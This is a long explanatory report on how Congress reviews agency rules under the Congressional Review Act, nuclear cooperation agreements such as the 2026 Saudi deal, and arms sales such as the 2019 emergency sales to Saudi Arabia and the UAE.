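On 30 December 2024, three weeks before Joe Biden left office, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule on overdraft fees at very large banks. A bank would have to treat an overdraft as a loan, with the legal protections that apply to similar credit, unless it charged a small fee that only covered its costs and losses.

The Congressional Review Act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). A "major" rule, broadly one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, must then wait at least 60 days before taking effect. The overdraft rule was not due to take effect until October 2025.

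Members have 60 days to introduce a disapproval resolution, not counting long adjournments, and the Senate can use the fast-track rules for 60 days of session. The old Congress ended on 3 January 2025, long before either period could run out. Under the act's carry-over clause, the new Congress could treat the rule as arriving on the fifteenth working day of the new session, and both periods began again.

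Republicans introduced resolutions in both houses. Under the act, a resolution must state that Congress disapproves the rule and that the rule shall have no force or effect. If a Senate committee has not reported a resolution after 20 days, 30 senators can sign a petition to remove it from the committee. The Senate can then debate it for no more than ten hours and cannot amend it. The Senate passed its resolution by 52 votes to 48 in March 2025, eight votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster.

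The House has no comparable procedure under the act. Its majority leaders decide whether to bring up a resolution, and then set the terms of debate by a separate vote. The House passed the Senate's resolution by 217 to 211 in April, and Donald Trump signed it on 9 May.

The discharge petition helps the Senate minority as well as the majority. In May 2026, according to Newsroom America, senators introduced nine resolutions to stop the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from withdrawing consumer protections, including some on overdrafts. Thirty senators can force such a resolution out of committee and demand a vote on taking it up. The majority can still vote no, and Trump could veto a resolution that passed.

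The carry-over clause gives agencies a reason to finish important rules before a President's last summer in office, which is why the Biden administration issued some of its main rules early. The clause also applies between two sessions of the same Congress, so rules that the Trump administration submitted from 19 August 2025 received a second review period in early 2026. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. They will be able to use the clause against rules from late 2026, but Trump will still be in office to veto their resolutions.

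### Thirty years of disapprovals

GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* lists every resolution enacted since 1996. There were 43 by August 2026:

| Year | Rules disapproved | President who signed |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 | George W. Bush |
| 2017 | 15 | Donald Trump |
| 2018 | 1 | Donald Trump |
| 2021 | 3 | Joe Biden |
| 2025 | 22 | Donald Trump |
| 2026, to 9 August | 1 | Donald Trump |

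In 42 of these cases, officials had made the decision under an earlier President. The exception was a July 2017 CFPB rule on arbitration clauses in consumer contracts, which the bureau issued when Trump was already in office but an Obama appointee still ran it.

Congress has also passed resolutions against a sitting President's rules. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* counted 17 vetoed resolutions by December 2025, 11 of them by Biden in 2023 and 2024, and none of the 17 repealed a rule. The act has therefore given Congress a quick way to repeal rules from the last months of a previous administration, but very little control over the current administration's rules.

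### What counts as a rule?

The act covers agency statements of policy with future effect, including many that an agency would not call rules. It excludes rules "of particular applicability", such as a decision on one company's case, and certain matters of internal management. Members who think an agency has failed to submit a rule can ask GAO for an opinion. If GAO agrees, Congress treats the opinion as a submission of the rule, and the review period begins.

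The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) found that 13 of the 22 disapprovals in 2025 followed the usual route, in which a new Congress reviews rules from the last months of the old administration. Of the other nine, six concerned decisions about federal land and three concerned vehicle emissions in California.

The land decisions included four resource management plans, which set out how the government will use an area for purposes such as mining, grazing and recreation. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran 2026) explains that the Interior Department had never treated these plans as rules or sent them to Congress. In 2025 GAO decided that all four were rules. Its opinions also let Congress disapprove much older decisions, such as a plan for Alaska's petroleum reserve that the department had adopted in April 2022 and Congress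 disapproved in December 2025.

GAO had a reasonable case for treating the land plans as rules, because the definition of a rule is broad and the plans guide later decisions. But there are many similar documents that agencies never submitted to Congress, so a future Congress could search years of past decisions for ones to cancel. Environmental groups have also asked whether the remaining land plans are in force, since a rule cannot take effect until the agency submits it.

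The California dispute went further, because Congress acted against GAO's advice. The Clean Air Act lets California set stricter vehicle standards than the federal government if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants a waiver. Under Biden, the EPA granted waivers for three sets of standards, including one that would require more new trucks to be zero-emission by 2035. Trump's EPA sent the waivers to Congress as rules in February 2025. GAO repeated its 2023 opinion that the waivers were not rules and that, even if they were, they applied only to a particular case. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, agreed with GAO.

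Senate Republicans went ahead anyway. According to the American Action Forum, a think tank that tracks these resolutions, the Senate settled the relevant points of order through votes on a different resolution, about hydrogen vehicle safety. The Senate then passed the three California resolutions, and Trump signed them in June.

Congress could always have cancelled the waivers by an ordinary law, but opponents might have needed 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. If a waiver counted as a rule, they needed only 51. The vote on California also resembled the House's vote on Chadha, because Congress reversed a decision that had favoured one applicant. But both houses passed the resolutions and the President signed them, so Burger's objection does not apply.

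In April 2026 Congress disapproved a 2023 order closing about 225,000 acres of national forest in Minnesota to new mining for twenty years. According to the American Action Forum, nobody had originally recognised the order as a rule, and GAO had issued no opinion on it. Congress could no longer use the concurrent-resolution clause in the 1976 land statute, but it achieved the same result with a joint resolution that Trump was willing to sign.

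The practice has continued. In early December 2026, Newsroom America reported that a resolution against an EPA decision on California's emission standards for ships in port was on the Senate's schedule for the day.

### Which disputes can courts hear?

Courts have so far played little part in deciding what counts as a rule, because the act bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it. One appeals court refused to consider a complaint that an agency had failed to submit a rule.

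Two appeals courts have held that the bar does not cover constitutional challenges, but both then upheld the act. California and other states have brought a different constitutional challenge, arguing that Congress used the act to disapprove a state's rules instead of a federal agency's. The trial court had not ruled by February 2026.

Judges have given more attention to the bar on reissuing a rule. After Congress disapproves a rule, the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same" form unless a later law authorises it. For years only Congress enforced this limit. In 2017 it disapproved a Labor Department rule on drug tests for people claiming unemployment benefits. The department issued a more flexible version in 2019, and Congress did not overturn it.

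In August 2025 the Sixth Circuit became the first court to decide whether a new rule was too similar to a disapproved one. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had issued a broad privacy order in 2016, with a section on telling customers about data breaches. Congress disapproved the order in 2017. In 2024 the FCC issued an order that dealt only with data breaches, and telecommunications companies sued.

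In *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*, the court held that it could hear the case because the FCC had issued the new order under its own statutory powers, not under the Congressional Review Act. A divided court then upheld the order. The majority compared the two orders as a whole and found the second much narrower. It also found that their breach requirements differed. The 2024 requirements, for example, covered relay services for people with hearing or speech impairments and gave companies more freedom in how to notify customers.

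The dissenting judge thought that disapproving an order also disapproved each of its parts, because the legal definition of a rule includes "the whole or a part" of an agency statement. He considered the FCC's changes minor and warned that agencies could evade Congress by making small edits. The majority's approach lets an agency reissue a long rule in pieces, but the dissent's could stop an agency from reusing a harmless definition just because it once appeared in a disapproved rule. The decision may not last, since the FCC has had the case paused while it reconsiders the order.

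The bar on reissuing substantially the same rule creates another problem when a statute requires the agency to make a rule. In 2022 Congress ordered the EPA to charge oil and gas companies for methane emissions. In March 2025 it disapproved the EPA's rule for collecting the charge, so the agency still had to act but could not do so in substantially the same way. Congress later postponed the charge until 2034, when the EPA will need a rule different enough from the first to comply with the bar.

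### How the House stopped the calendar

Fast-track rules usually appear in statutes, but they do not bind Congress as other laws bind the public. The Constitution lets each house make its own rules of procedure. Statutes with fast-track rules generally acknowledge that either house may at any time change the rules that apply to it. A house does not need the agreement of the other house or the President to do so.

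The House used this power to avoid votes on Trump's tariffs. Under the National Emergencies Act, a House committee has fifteen calendar days to report a resolution ending an emergency, and the House must vote within three calendar days after that. On 11 March 2025 the House adopted a resolution that set the terms for debating several other measures. One clause provided that no day for the rest of the session would count as a calendar day for resolutions to end the emergencies behind the tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, so the fifteen days could not run out.

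In April 2025, the House stopped counting days toward a forced vote on the worldwide tariffs, and in September it extended the suspension to the end of January 2026. Republican leaders tried to renew it in February, but three Republicans joined the Democrats and the attempt failed by 214 votes to 217. The House voted against the Canada tariffs the next day.

The Senate did the reverse with the California waivers, when a majority extended fast-track rules to decisions that GAO and the parliamentarian thought those rules did not cover. In both houses, the rules protected a resolution only while a majority was willing to follow them.

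The effect of stopping the calendar depends on what happens if Congress does not vote. The tariffs were already in force, so delaying a vote helped the President. Under an approval procedure, the same manoeuvre would keep his proposal from taking effect, so his own party's leaders would have little reason to use it.

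## How does Congress review nuclear cooperation agreements?

Congress reviews a nuclear cooperation agreement for 90 days before it can take effect. If the agreement meets nine conditions in the Atomic Energy Act, it takes effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval. If the President exempts the agreement from any of those conditions, it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution of approval. Congress appears never to have blocked an agreement by enacting a resolution of disapproval, but it held up one with China for twelve years and attached conditions to one with India. In 2026 it was reviewing an agreement that might eventually let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium.

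### What an agreement must contain

A country can use much of the same nuclear technology to generate electricity and to make weapons. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can enrich it further for a bomb, and a country can also make a bomb with plutonium separated from used fuel (reprocessing). Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 therefore requires a cooperation agreement, often called a 123 agreement, before American companies can export reactors, their critical parts or reactor fuel. The United States has 26 such agreements, covering about 50 countries, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026).

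The law sets nine conditions for an agreement with a country that has no recognised nuclear weapons. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for the Congressional Research Service, describe them. In plain words:

1. Safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting to detect diversion to weapons, apply permanently to everything the United States supplies.
2. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, applies safeguards to all the country's peaceful nuclear activities, including those without American equipment.
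3. The country does not use the supplies for nuclear explosives or any other military purpose.
4. The United States can demand the supplies back if the country explodes a nuclear device or breaks off its safeguards agreement.
5. The country does not pass the supplies on without American consent.
6. It protects nuclear material against theft and sabotage.
7. It gets American approval before enriching or reprocessing material that the agreement covers.
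8. It gets American approval for storing plutonium and highly enriched uranium.
9. The same terms apply to anything it produces or builds with sensitive American nuclear technology.

These conditions do not stop a country from enriching its own uranium in a plant built without American help. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave up all enrichment and reprocessing on its territory in its 2009 agreement. This commitment became known as the "gold standard", but the law has never required it.

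An agreement permits trade, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must still license exports. The Energy Secretary can authorise companies to share reactor designs or train foreign operators without an agreement, so Congress's review covers equipment and fuel more fully than knowledge.

### How the 90 days run

Before the review, the State Department prepares a proliferation assessment, which explains how the agreement meets the law's requirements, and a classified annex. The President must also find in writing that the agreement will promote American security and not put it at unreasonable risk. The review then has these stages:

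- **Days 1 to 30.** The President sends the text and assessment to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Foreign Relations Committees and consults them.
- **Day 31.** The 60-day review begins with the formal submission to Congress. Each house automatically receives a joint resolution, which approves or disapproves the agreement depending on whether the President has exempted it from a condition. In practice Presidents send everything on day 1.
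- **Days 31 to 75.** The committees hold hearings and make recommendations. A committee that has not reported its resolution after 45 days loses control of it.
- **Days 76 to 90.** Both houses can vote under fast-track rules. To stop an agreement that meets all nine conditions, a disapproval must become law before the period ends.

If the committees use all their time, only fifteen days remain for two floor votes, the President's decision and any attempt to override his veto. The Constitution gives him ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure. A President who took all ten would leave Congress three or four days for the floor votes and any override attempt. Committees can report sooner, but a chair who supports the agreement has no reason to hurry.

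The law counts days of "continuous session", which include weekends and exclude only days when either house has adjourned for more than three days under a concurrent resolution. Members can spend weeks away from Washington without stopping the count if their chamber holds brief formal meetings every few days. But if a two-year Congress adjourns for the last time before the period ends, the count starts over in the next Congress.

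That rule can delay agreements that nobody opposes. Barack Obama submitted a renewed agreement with Australia in May 2010, and in November the House passed a bill to approve it in case too few days remained to complete the review. There were enough days, so the Senate did not need to act. In 2016 Congress enacted a law approving a renewal with Norway because too few days remained for the usual review.

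### Why there are two defaults

When an agreement meets all nine conditions, Congress has already set its basic terms by law, so it is fairly reasonable to treat Congress's silence as acceptance. Members also do not have to vote on routine renewals. When a President wants to waive a condition, he is asking for an exception to those terms, so he must win a vote in both houses. He must also find that insisting on the condition would seriously harm nonproliferation aims or endanger American security.

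Congress developed this arrangement over three decades. The 1954 act required the President only to submit an agreement to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and wait 30 days. In 1974 Congress gave itself the power to reject agreements on larger reactors by concurrent resolution. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 tightened the conditions for agreements and required safeguards on all of a partner's peaceful nuclear activities. After *Chadha*, a concurrent resolution could no longer bind the President, so in 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution of disapproval for ordinary agreements and a joint resolution of approval for exempted ones.

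Congress did not update the whole act. If the NRC refuses an export licence, the President can overrule it and send his decision to Congress for 60 days. The act still provides for Congress to stop the export by concurrent resolution. Kerr and Nikitin consider that clause arguably unconstitutional and suggest that Congress pass a joint resolution or a bill instead.

None of the agreements now in force is exempted. Presidents may have avoided exemptions because they did not want to depend on a vote in Congress. But the conditions may seldom have required difficult concessions, because most partners had already promised to accept full safeguards when they joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

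How well the pairing works depends on how well the nine conditions match the danger. In the 1990s the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors look for nuclear sites a government has not declared. Among America's current partners, only Argentina and Brazil have not signed one. But a country that refuses the protocol can still meet all nine conditions, and Congress can then stop the agreement only by enacting a law to disapprove it. The conditions in an AGI statute with this design could also become outdated, probably faster.

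Congress dealt with the protocol separately in 2019, in the defence act for fiscal year 2020. If a new partner is not applying the protocol, the President may not submit the proliferation assessment until 90 days after he has sent four committees a report on how the agreement would serve American security. Congress does not have to vote to approve an agreement just because the protocol is missing, as it would if the President waived one of the nine conditions.

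### China, India and Russia

Ronald Reagan submitted an agreement with China in 1985, soon after Congress changed the procedure. Congress enacted a joint resolution that approved the agreement but barred export licences under it until the President certified that China would use the exports only for peaceful purposes. The President also had to report on China's nonproliferation policies and wait another 30 days of session. After the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation by law and required another certification. Bill Clinton made the certifications in January 1998, and the last waiting period ended that March.

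Congress delayed the trade for those twelve years through two ordinary laws, both signed by Presidents. The 1985 resolution gave Reagan the approval he wanted for his agreement, but it also placed conditions on export licences, so Congress could stop the trade without rejecting the agreement.

India could not meet the condition on full safeguards because it kept part of its nuclear programme closed to inspectors. It had nuclear weapons, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only countries that tested a device before 1967. In 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which let the President waive several requirements for India. George W. Bush submitted the agreement on 10 September 2008. The House approved it by 298 votes to 117 and the Senate by 86 to 13, and Bush signed the approval on 8 October, four weeks after submitting the agreement. An approval procedure can therefore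 be quicker than a 90-day review when both parties support the decision.

Congress used the approval law to gain some continuing control. The law required Presidents to keep the two foreign affairs committees informed about all future nuclear negotiations. It also set a procedure for reviewing later arrangements under which India could reprocess American-supplied fuel. When the two governments signed such an arrangement in July 2010, Congress had 30 days of session to disapprove it but did not.

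Bush signed an agreement with Russia in May 2008 and sent it to Congress the same month. Russia went to war with Georgia in August, and Bush withdrew the agreement from review in September. Obama resubmitted it in May 2010, and it took effect in January 2011 without a vote of approval. The submission requirement gave Bush a convenient point to stop, but neither house had voted against the agreement. The war seems a better explanation for the delay than congressional pressure.

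### The Saudi agreement of 2026

On 22 July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 30-year agreement that would let American companies build reactors in the kingdom. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) explains that any uranium enrichment there would depend on a two-year joint study of whether it made commercial sense. According to FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), the agreement could allow enrichment to just under 20 percent. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, quoted in KJLH's *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal*, said reaching 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach the 90 percent used in weapons.

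The agreement did not require Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol. Saudi Arabia agreed instead to a bilateral safeguards arrangement limited to facilities covered by the agreement. The administration said the agreement met every requirement of the Atomic Energy Act. According to a memo described in NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), the United States would not have to transfer enrichment technology. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, called the inspection terms satisfactory.

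Because Donald Trump had not exempted the agreement from any condition, it could take effect unless Congress enacted a resolution disapproving it. The UAE's agreement, which bans enrichment, had gone through the same procedure.

Trump submitted the Saudi agreement on 24 August, but Congress was in recess, so the 90-day count began on 14 September. The House left Washington two days later for the midterm election campaign. Its weeks away still counted toward the 90 days, which were due to end on 13 December, 90 calendar days after they began. (The Associated Press gave the date as 14 December.) Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey, both Democrats, introduced a disapproval resolution on 15 October, and the committee's 45 days ran until the end of November.

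Merkley accused the administration of choosing dates that would prevent a vote. He had secured a Senate vote, but he believed the House could no longer vote in time, according to Jewish Insider's *Merkley, Markey move to force vote on Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that the House has no fast-track procedure for bringing the resolution to the floor against its leaders' wishes.

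The Senate had not yet voted in early December. Aides from both parties expected a close result but doubted that Congress could override a veto, according to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*, an Associated Press report. Several Republicans were uneasy, including John Kennedy of Louisiana, who said it made no sense to stop one Middle Eastern country from getting a weapon while encouraging another.

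Secrecy also weakened the review. AP's *Trump has submitted civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress* (2026) reported that the administration had submitted the whole agreement as classified, which was unusual. The administration later released the main text but kept two side letters secret. According to JNS's *House Dems introduce resolution to disapprove Saudi nuclear deal*, sixteen Democratic and two Republican senators asked for the letters' release, and the administration refused. Merkley had read the letters and thought nothing in them needed to be secret, but he could not explain why in public.

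After the review period ended, the agreement would still not take effect until the two governments exchanged diplomatic letters. Trump said he would not complete it until Saudi Arabia normalised relations with Israel, a condition that is not in the agreement's text. The President could therefore still delay the agreement after Congress's review ended.

Merkley and Markey planned to continue under the new Democratic majorities in January. They also wanted the administration to promise in writing that it would not transfer enrichment technology after the two-year study without a second review and vote, but it had not agreed to do so by early December. The 2008 India law provided for a later review of reprocessing. A new law could do the same for Saudi enrichment, but Trump could veto it. He would have less reason than Reagan had to accept conditions on an agreement that no longer needed Congress's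 help.

### Should Congress have to approve every agreement?

Members have introduced several proposals to let Congress approve the terms of any agreement before it enters into force, according to Lawfare's *Civil Nuclear Cooperation Through 123 Agreements*. In the Saudi case, a few doubtful Republican senators could embarrass Trump under the disapproval procedure but could not stop him. If he had needed Congress's approval, the same senators might have decided the outcome, and he would have had to offer them something, such as the side letters or a second vote on enrichment.

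Congress could probably manage the extra votes. Markey said the administration claimed to be preparing up to 20 more nuclear energy agreements. The laws on India and Norway suggest that Congress can approve a broadly supported agreement promptly, although the Norway law took six months.

The executive has mainly objected to fixed terms that would limit its room to negotiate. After a review in 2013, the Obama administration decided to judge each partner individually instead of requiring all of them to give up enrichment. As a senator, Marco Rubio worked with Markey on a bill to prevent Saudi enrichment, but as Secretary of State in 2026 he argued that Saudi Arabia could have turned to China or Russia and that the United States had to adjust its agreements to that competition.

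This argument also counts somewhat against requiring congressional approval, because a partner might choose a supplier whose legislature could not reject the deal. It is a less convincing defence of omitting the Additional Protocol. Merkley pointed out that Russia and China also support the protocol, though that does not prove they would insist on it when competing for a contract.

Congress could keep both procedures but change the conditions that determine which one applies. In 2025 and 2026, members proposed a bill and an amendment on whether a partner should have to bring the Additional Protocol into force. If Congress made the protocol a tenth condition, an agreement like the Saudi one would need an exemption, so it could take effect only if Congress enacted its approval. Agreements with most existing partners could still take effect without a vote. Trump could veto that change too, so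 Congress would have the best chance of enacting it under a President who was not trying to complete such an agreement.

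## Why could Congress not stop the 2019 arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE?

Congress could not stop the sales because Donald Trump vetoed its resolutions against them, and the Senate fell well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. His Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, had also declared an emergency, which let the administration approve the sales without waiting for Congress to review them. Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a resolution of disapproval, although members' opposition has delayed some sales and changed others.

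### How Congress reviews an arms sale

The Arms Export Control Act covers two main kinds of sale. In a government sale, the Defense Department obtains weapons on behalf of a foreign government. In a commercial sale, an American company deals with the foreign government directly and needs an export licence from the State Department. If a sale is large enough, the President must formally notify Congress and wait before the Defense Department makes its offer or the State Department issues the licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) sets out the thresholds:

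| | NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand | All other buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Review period | 15 calendar days | 30 calendar days |
| Major defence equipment | $25 million | $14 million |
| Other defence articles and services | $100 million | $50 million |
| Design and construction (government sales) | $300 million | $200 million |
| Firearms (commercial sales) | $1 million | $1 million |

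The days keep running when Congress is in recess. To stop the sale, Congress must enact a joint resolution of disapproval.

A single senator can usually force a vote. If the Senate Foreign Relations Committee does not report a resolution within ten days, any senator who supports it can move to discharge it from the committee. Senators can debate that motion for up to one hour and the resolution for up to ten hours, and they cannot amend the resolution. In the House, a resolution gets priority only after the Foreign Affairs Committee has reported it, and the act gives members no way to discharge it if the committee refuses to report it.

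Congress can also pass an ordinary law to stop or change a sale at any time until the buyer receives the weapons. But if it stops a sale after the two governments have signed a contract, the United States may have to pay for breaking the contract, and relations with the buyer will probably suffer more than if Congress had acted earlier. Members therefore have good reason to act before the contract is signed.

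The President can skip the review period by stating in his notice that an emergency requires an immediate sale in the interests of national security. He must give Congress a detailed justification, but the act does not define "emergency". A separate statute lets him set aside the act's requirements for up to $750 million of cash sales a year if he finds that doing so is vital to American security.

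### How a hold works

Most of the bargaining over an arms sale takes place before the formal notice to Congress. In February 1976 the Defense Department promised in a letter to give Congress confidential early notice of major sales. Since 2012 the State Department has used a "tiered review", under which it tells the two foreign affairs committees about a sale 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, depending on the buyer and the weapons.

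During this time, a committee leader who objects can place a hold on the sale. The State Department generally waits to send the formal notice until it has dealt with the objection. A State Department official told Congress in 2017 that the process was confidential so that members could raise concerns without harming relations with the buyer.

A hold has no legal force. Like the committee vetoes over agency spending, it works only if the executive is willing to respect it. The department can send the formal notice despite a hold, wait out the review period and approve the sale.

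### The record before 2019

In 1974 Congress gave itself the power to block large arms sales by concurrent resolution. The President had to wait 20 days before making a sale, and Congress extended this to 30 days in 1976. The 1974 law also included the emergency waiver, which let a President avoid this legislative veto by certifying an emergency.

The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024) lists 171 concurrent resolutions against arms sales. Only one, in 1981, reached a floor vote in both houses. The House voted 301 to 111 against selling Saudi Arabia radar surveillance aircraft and other equipment. Ronald Reagan then made written commitments about the sale, and the Senate supported him by 52 votes to 48. In 1985 Congress passed a law barring delivery of the surveillance aircraft until the President certified that those commitments had been met.

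After *Chadha*, Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution in February 1986. Two months later, Reagan proposed selling Saudi Arabia 1,700 Sidewinder missiles, 100 Harpoon missiles, and 200 launchers and 600 reloads for the Stinger, a portable anti-aircraft missile. Under the new procedure, the Senate voted against the sale by 73 to 22 and the House by 356 to 62.

Reagan vetoed the resolution on 21 May but promised the same day to drop the Stingers. On 5 June the Senate voted 66 to 34 for an override, one vote short of the required two-thirds, so the sale of the other missiles went ahead. The concession probably saved the veto, since 73 senators had opposed the original package. In 1989 the Senate fell short by the same count after George H. W. Bush vetoed a resolution on a fighter aircraft project with Japan.

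By November 2024, members had introduced 127 joint resolutions against arms sales, and one had become law. It concerned a 1985 sale to Jordan. The Senate opposed the sale by 97 votes to 1, and the resolution led Reagan to postpone it until at least early 1986.

### The holds and the emergency declaration

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) led a coalition that entered Yemen's civil war in 2015 against the Houthis, an armed movement that Iran supports. The United Nations estimated that coalition airstrikes had killed or injured 10,852 civilians by November 2018. One strike hit a school bus in August 2018 and killed 51 people, 40 of them children.

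Members of Congress responded by placing holds on sales of weapons the coalition could use in Yemen, especially precision-guided bombs. They let some defensive systems, such as air and missile defences, go ahead. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, members tried to further restrict sales to Saudi Arabia. By late March 2019 they were holding 16 proposed transfers to Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

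Pompeo asked his staff how the department could proceed anyway. His staff first proposed an emergency declaration on 3 April, according to CNN's *State Dept watchdog finds Saudi arms sale was legal* (2020), which drew on an unredacted copy of an official review. Pompeo briefed Congress on threats from Iran on 21 May and certified the emergency two days later. On 24 May he notified Congress of 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan, worth about $8.1 billion. Members had placed holds on 15 of them, six for more than a year.

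### The votes and the vetoes

On 5 June seven senators from both parties introduced 22 resolutions, one for each transfer. The Republican-controlled Senate passed them all on 20 June, two by separate votes and the other twenty together. The House took up three of them on 17 July:

| Transfer | Senate, 20 June | House, 17 July | Senate override, 29 July | Votes needed to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
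| Guided bombs and their production, Saudi Arabia | 53–45 | 238–190 | 45–40 | 57 |
| Guided bombs and missiles, UAE | 51–45 | 238–190 | 45–39 | 56 |
| Bomb fuzes, Saudi Arabia | 53–45 | 237–190 | 46–41 | 58 |

Trump vetoed all three resolutions on 24 July. An override needs two thirds of the members voting, and the Senate fell short by eleven or twelve votes each time. Many senators were absent, but if everyone had voted, the 53 who had opposed the Saudi sales in June would still have been too few. The House had no reason to vote on an override after the Senate had failed.

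### What the inspector general found

The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of State's Role in Arms Transfers* (2020) concluded that Pompeo had followed the act's requirements for the declaration by supplying the necessary certification, justification and notices. The inspector general's staff did not judge whether Iran's actions amounted to an emergency, because the act does not define the term and gives the executive wide discretion.

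The review also found that the department had not fully assessed the risk to civilians from the guided bombs. The details are in a classified annex, and the department withheld parts of it even from Congress.

Deliveries were slow for an emergency. According to CNN, the buyers had fully received only four of the 22 transfers by the time of the review in late 2019. The transfers included eight government sales worth $3.9 billion, of which only $20 million worth had begun. By November the Defense Department had made formal offers for six of the eight. The buyers had signed three of these offers and rejected one.

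The State Department replied that the most critical commercial deliveries took place almost immediately and that the declaration had signaled American resolve to Iran. The test under the act is whether the *sale* must be made immediately, so slow delivery does not make the declaration unlawful. But slow delivery makes it hard to believe that a 30-day wait would have endangered the buyers.

The dates raise the same doubt. If the department had sent formal notices on 3 April, when staff first proposed the declaration, the ordinary review would have ended on 3 May, about three weeks before Pompeo declared the emergency. Officials told the inspector general that the final decision coincided with increased threats from Iran. That may explain why Pompeo acted in late May, but the department had been looking for a way to complete these sales since early April.

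### Was the waiver or the veto decisive?

Because of the waiver, Congress lost the chance to vote while the sales were still proposals. The State Department had issued all 13 commercial export licences in the package by June, before any House vote. Opponents then had to ask Congress to cancel approved sales, which would also have meant breaking commitments to the buyers.

Congress probably could not have stopped the sales even with the ordinary 30-day review period. If Pompeo had sent the same notices on 24 May without declaring an emergency, that period would have ended on 23 June. The Senate voted three days before that date and the House more than three weeks after it. Even if the House had voted in time, Trump could have vetoed the resolutions and approved the sales when the period ended.

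The veto was therefore the decisive obstacle. Without it, the resolutions would have become law in July, when the buyers had not yet received most of the weapons and Congress could still have stopped their delivery.

However, restoring the old legislative veto would not have been enough to stop the sales. Under the 1974 law, the majorities that opposed the 2019 sales could have blocked an ordinary sale by concurrent resolution, but not one the President had certified as an emergency. The same waiver would also let the President bypass a requirement that Congress approve sales. To control sales like these, Congress would need both a vote that the President cannot veto in practice and a much narrower definition of an emergency.

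### Arms votes since 2019

The Senate came close to a majority against Trump again in December 2020, over drones, bombs and F-35 fighters for the UAE. It has not come as close since. These votes were on whether to take a disapproval resolution out of committee, or to advance it:

| Year | Buyer | For the resolution | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | UAE, drones and munitions | 46 | 50 |
| 2020 | UAE, F-35 fighters | 47 | 49 |
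| 2021 | Saudi Arabia | 30 | 67 |
| 2022 | Egypt | 19 | 80 |
| 2024 | Turkey | 13 | 79 |
| 2024 | Israel, best of three votes | 19 | 78 |
| July 2025 | Israel, better of two votes | 27 | 70 |
| April 2026 | Israel, bulldozers | 40 | 59 |
| April 2026 | Israel, bombs | 36 | 63 |

Senate support for blocking arms sales to Israel has grown quickly, but only among Democrats. Bernard, in *Nearly all Senate Democrats vote to block Israel arms sales*, noted that 15 senators supported a resolution to block sales in April 2025. A year later, 40 of the 47 members of the Democratic caucus did, and no Republican joined them. Newsmax's *Many Senate Dems Join GOP Backing of Israel Military Sales* (2026), a Reuters report, said supporters did not expect to win but hoped the votes would press the U.S. and Israeli governments to do more to protect civilians.

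Those votes may have some influence as warnings, but they are much further from a veto-proof majority than the 1986 votes on the Saudi missiles. Even if both houses passed a resolution, Trump could veto it, as he did in 2019.

### The spread of emergency waivers

The inspector general listed three emergency waivers under the act before 2019, all during a war or an invasion in the region. (The Congressional Research Service also mentions earlier waivers for Kuwait and Israel.) Presidents of both parties have used the waiver more often since:

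| Date | Buyers | Circumstances or weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | North Yemen | Conflict with South Yemen |
| 1984 | Saudi Arabia | Iran–Iraq War |
| 1990 | Saudi Arabia | Iraq's invasion of Kuwait |
| May 2019 | Saudi Arabia, UAE, Jordan | 22 transfers, citing threats from Iran |
| April 2022 | Ukraine | Ammunition |
| December 2023, twice | Israel | Tank and artillery ammunition |
| April and May 2024 | Ukraine | Missile system support and rocket launchers |
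| February 2025 | Israel | Bulldozers and bombs |
| March 2026 | Israel, UAE, Jordan, Kuwait | Bombs, missiles, radars and aircraft support |
| May 2026 | Israel, UAE, Kuwait, Qatar | Guided rockets and air-defence systems |

The March 2026 waivers came early in the U.S.-Israeli war against Iran. A week after the Gulf waivers, three senators introduced *Providing for congressional disapproval of the proposed foreign military sales* (2026), a Senate resolution against sales to the UAE. Legis1, a legislative news and data service, reported the May waivers and argued that the administration now treats emergency authority as routine.

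The number of waivers alone does not prove abuse. Ukraine was fighting an invasion in 2022, and selling air defences to Gulf states during a war with Iran resembles the 1990 case more than the 2019 one. The 2019 declaration stands out because it released so many transfers to which members had already objected. But the same rules apply to all these cases under the act. The executive decides what counts as an emergency, and Congress can overrule it only by passing a law.

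### Do holds make up for the missing vote?

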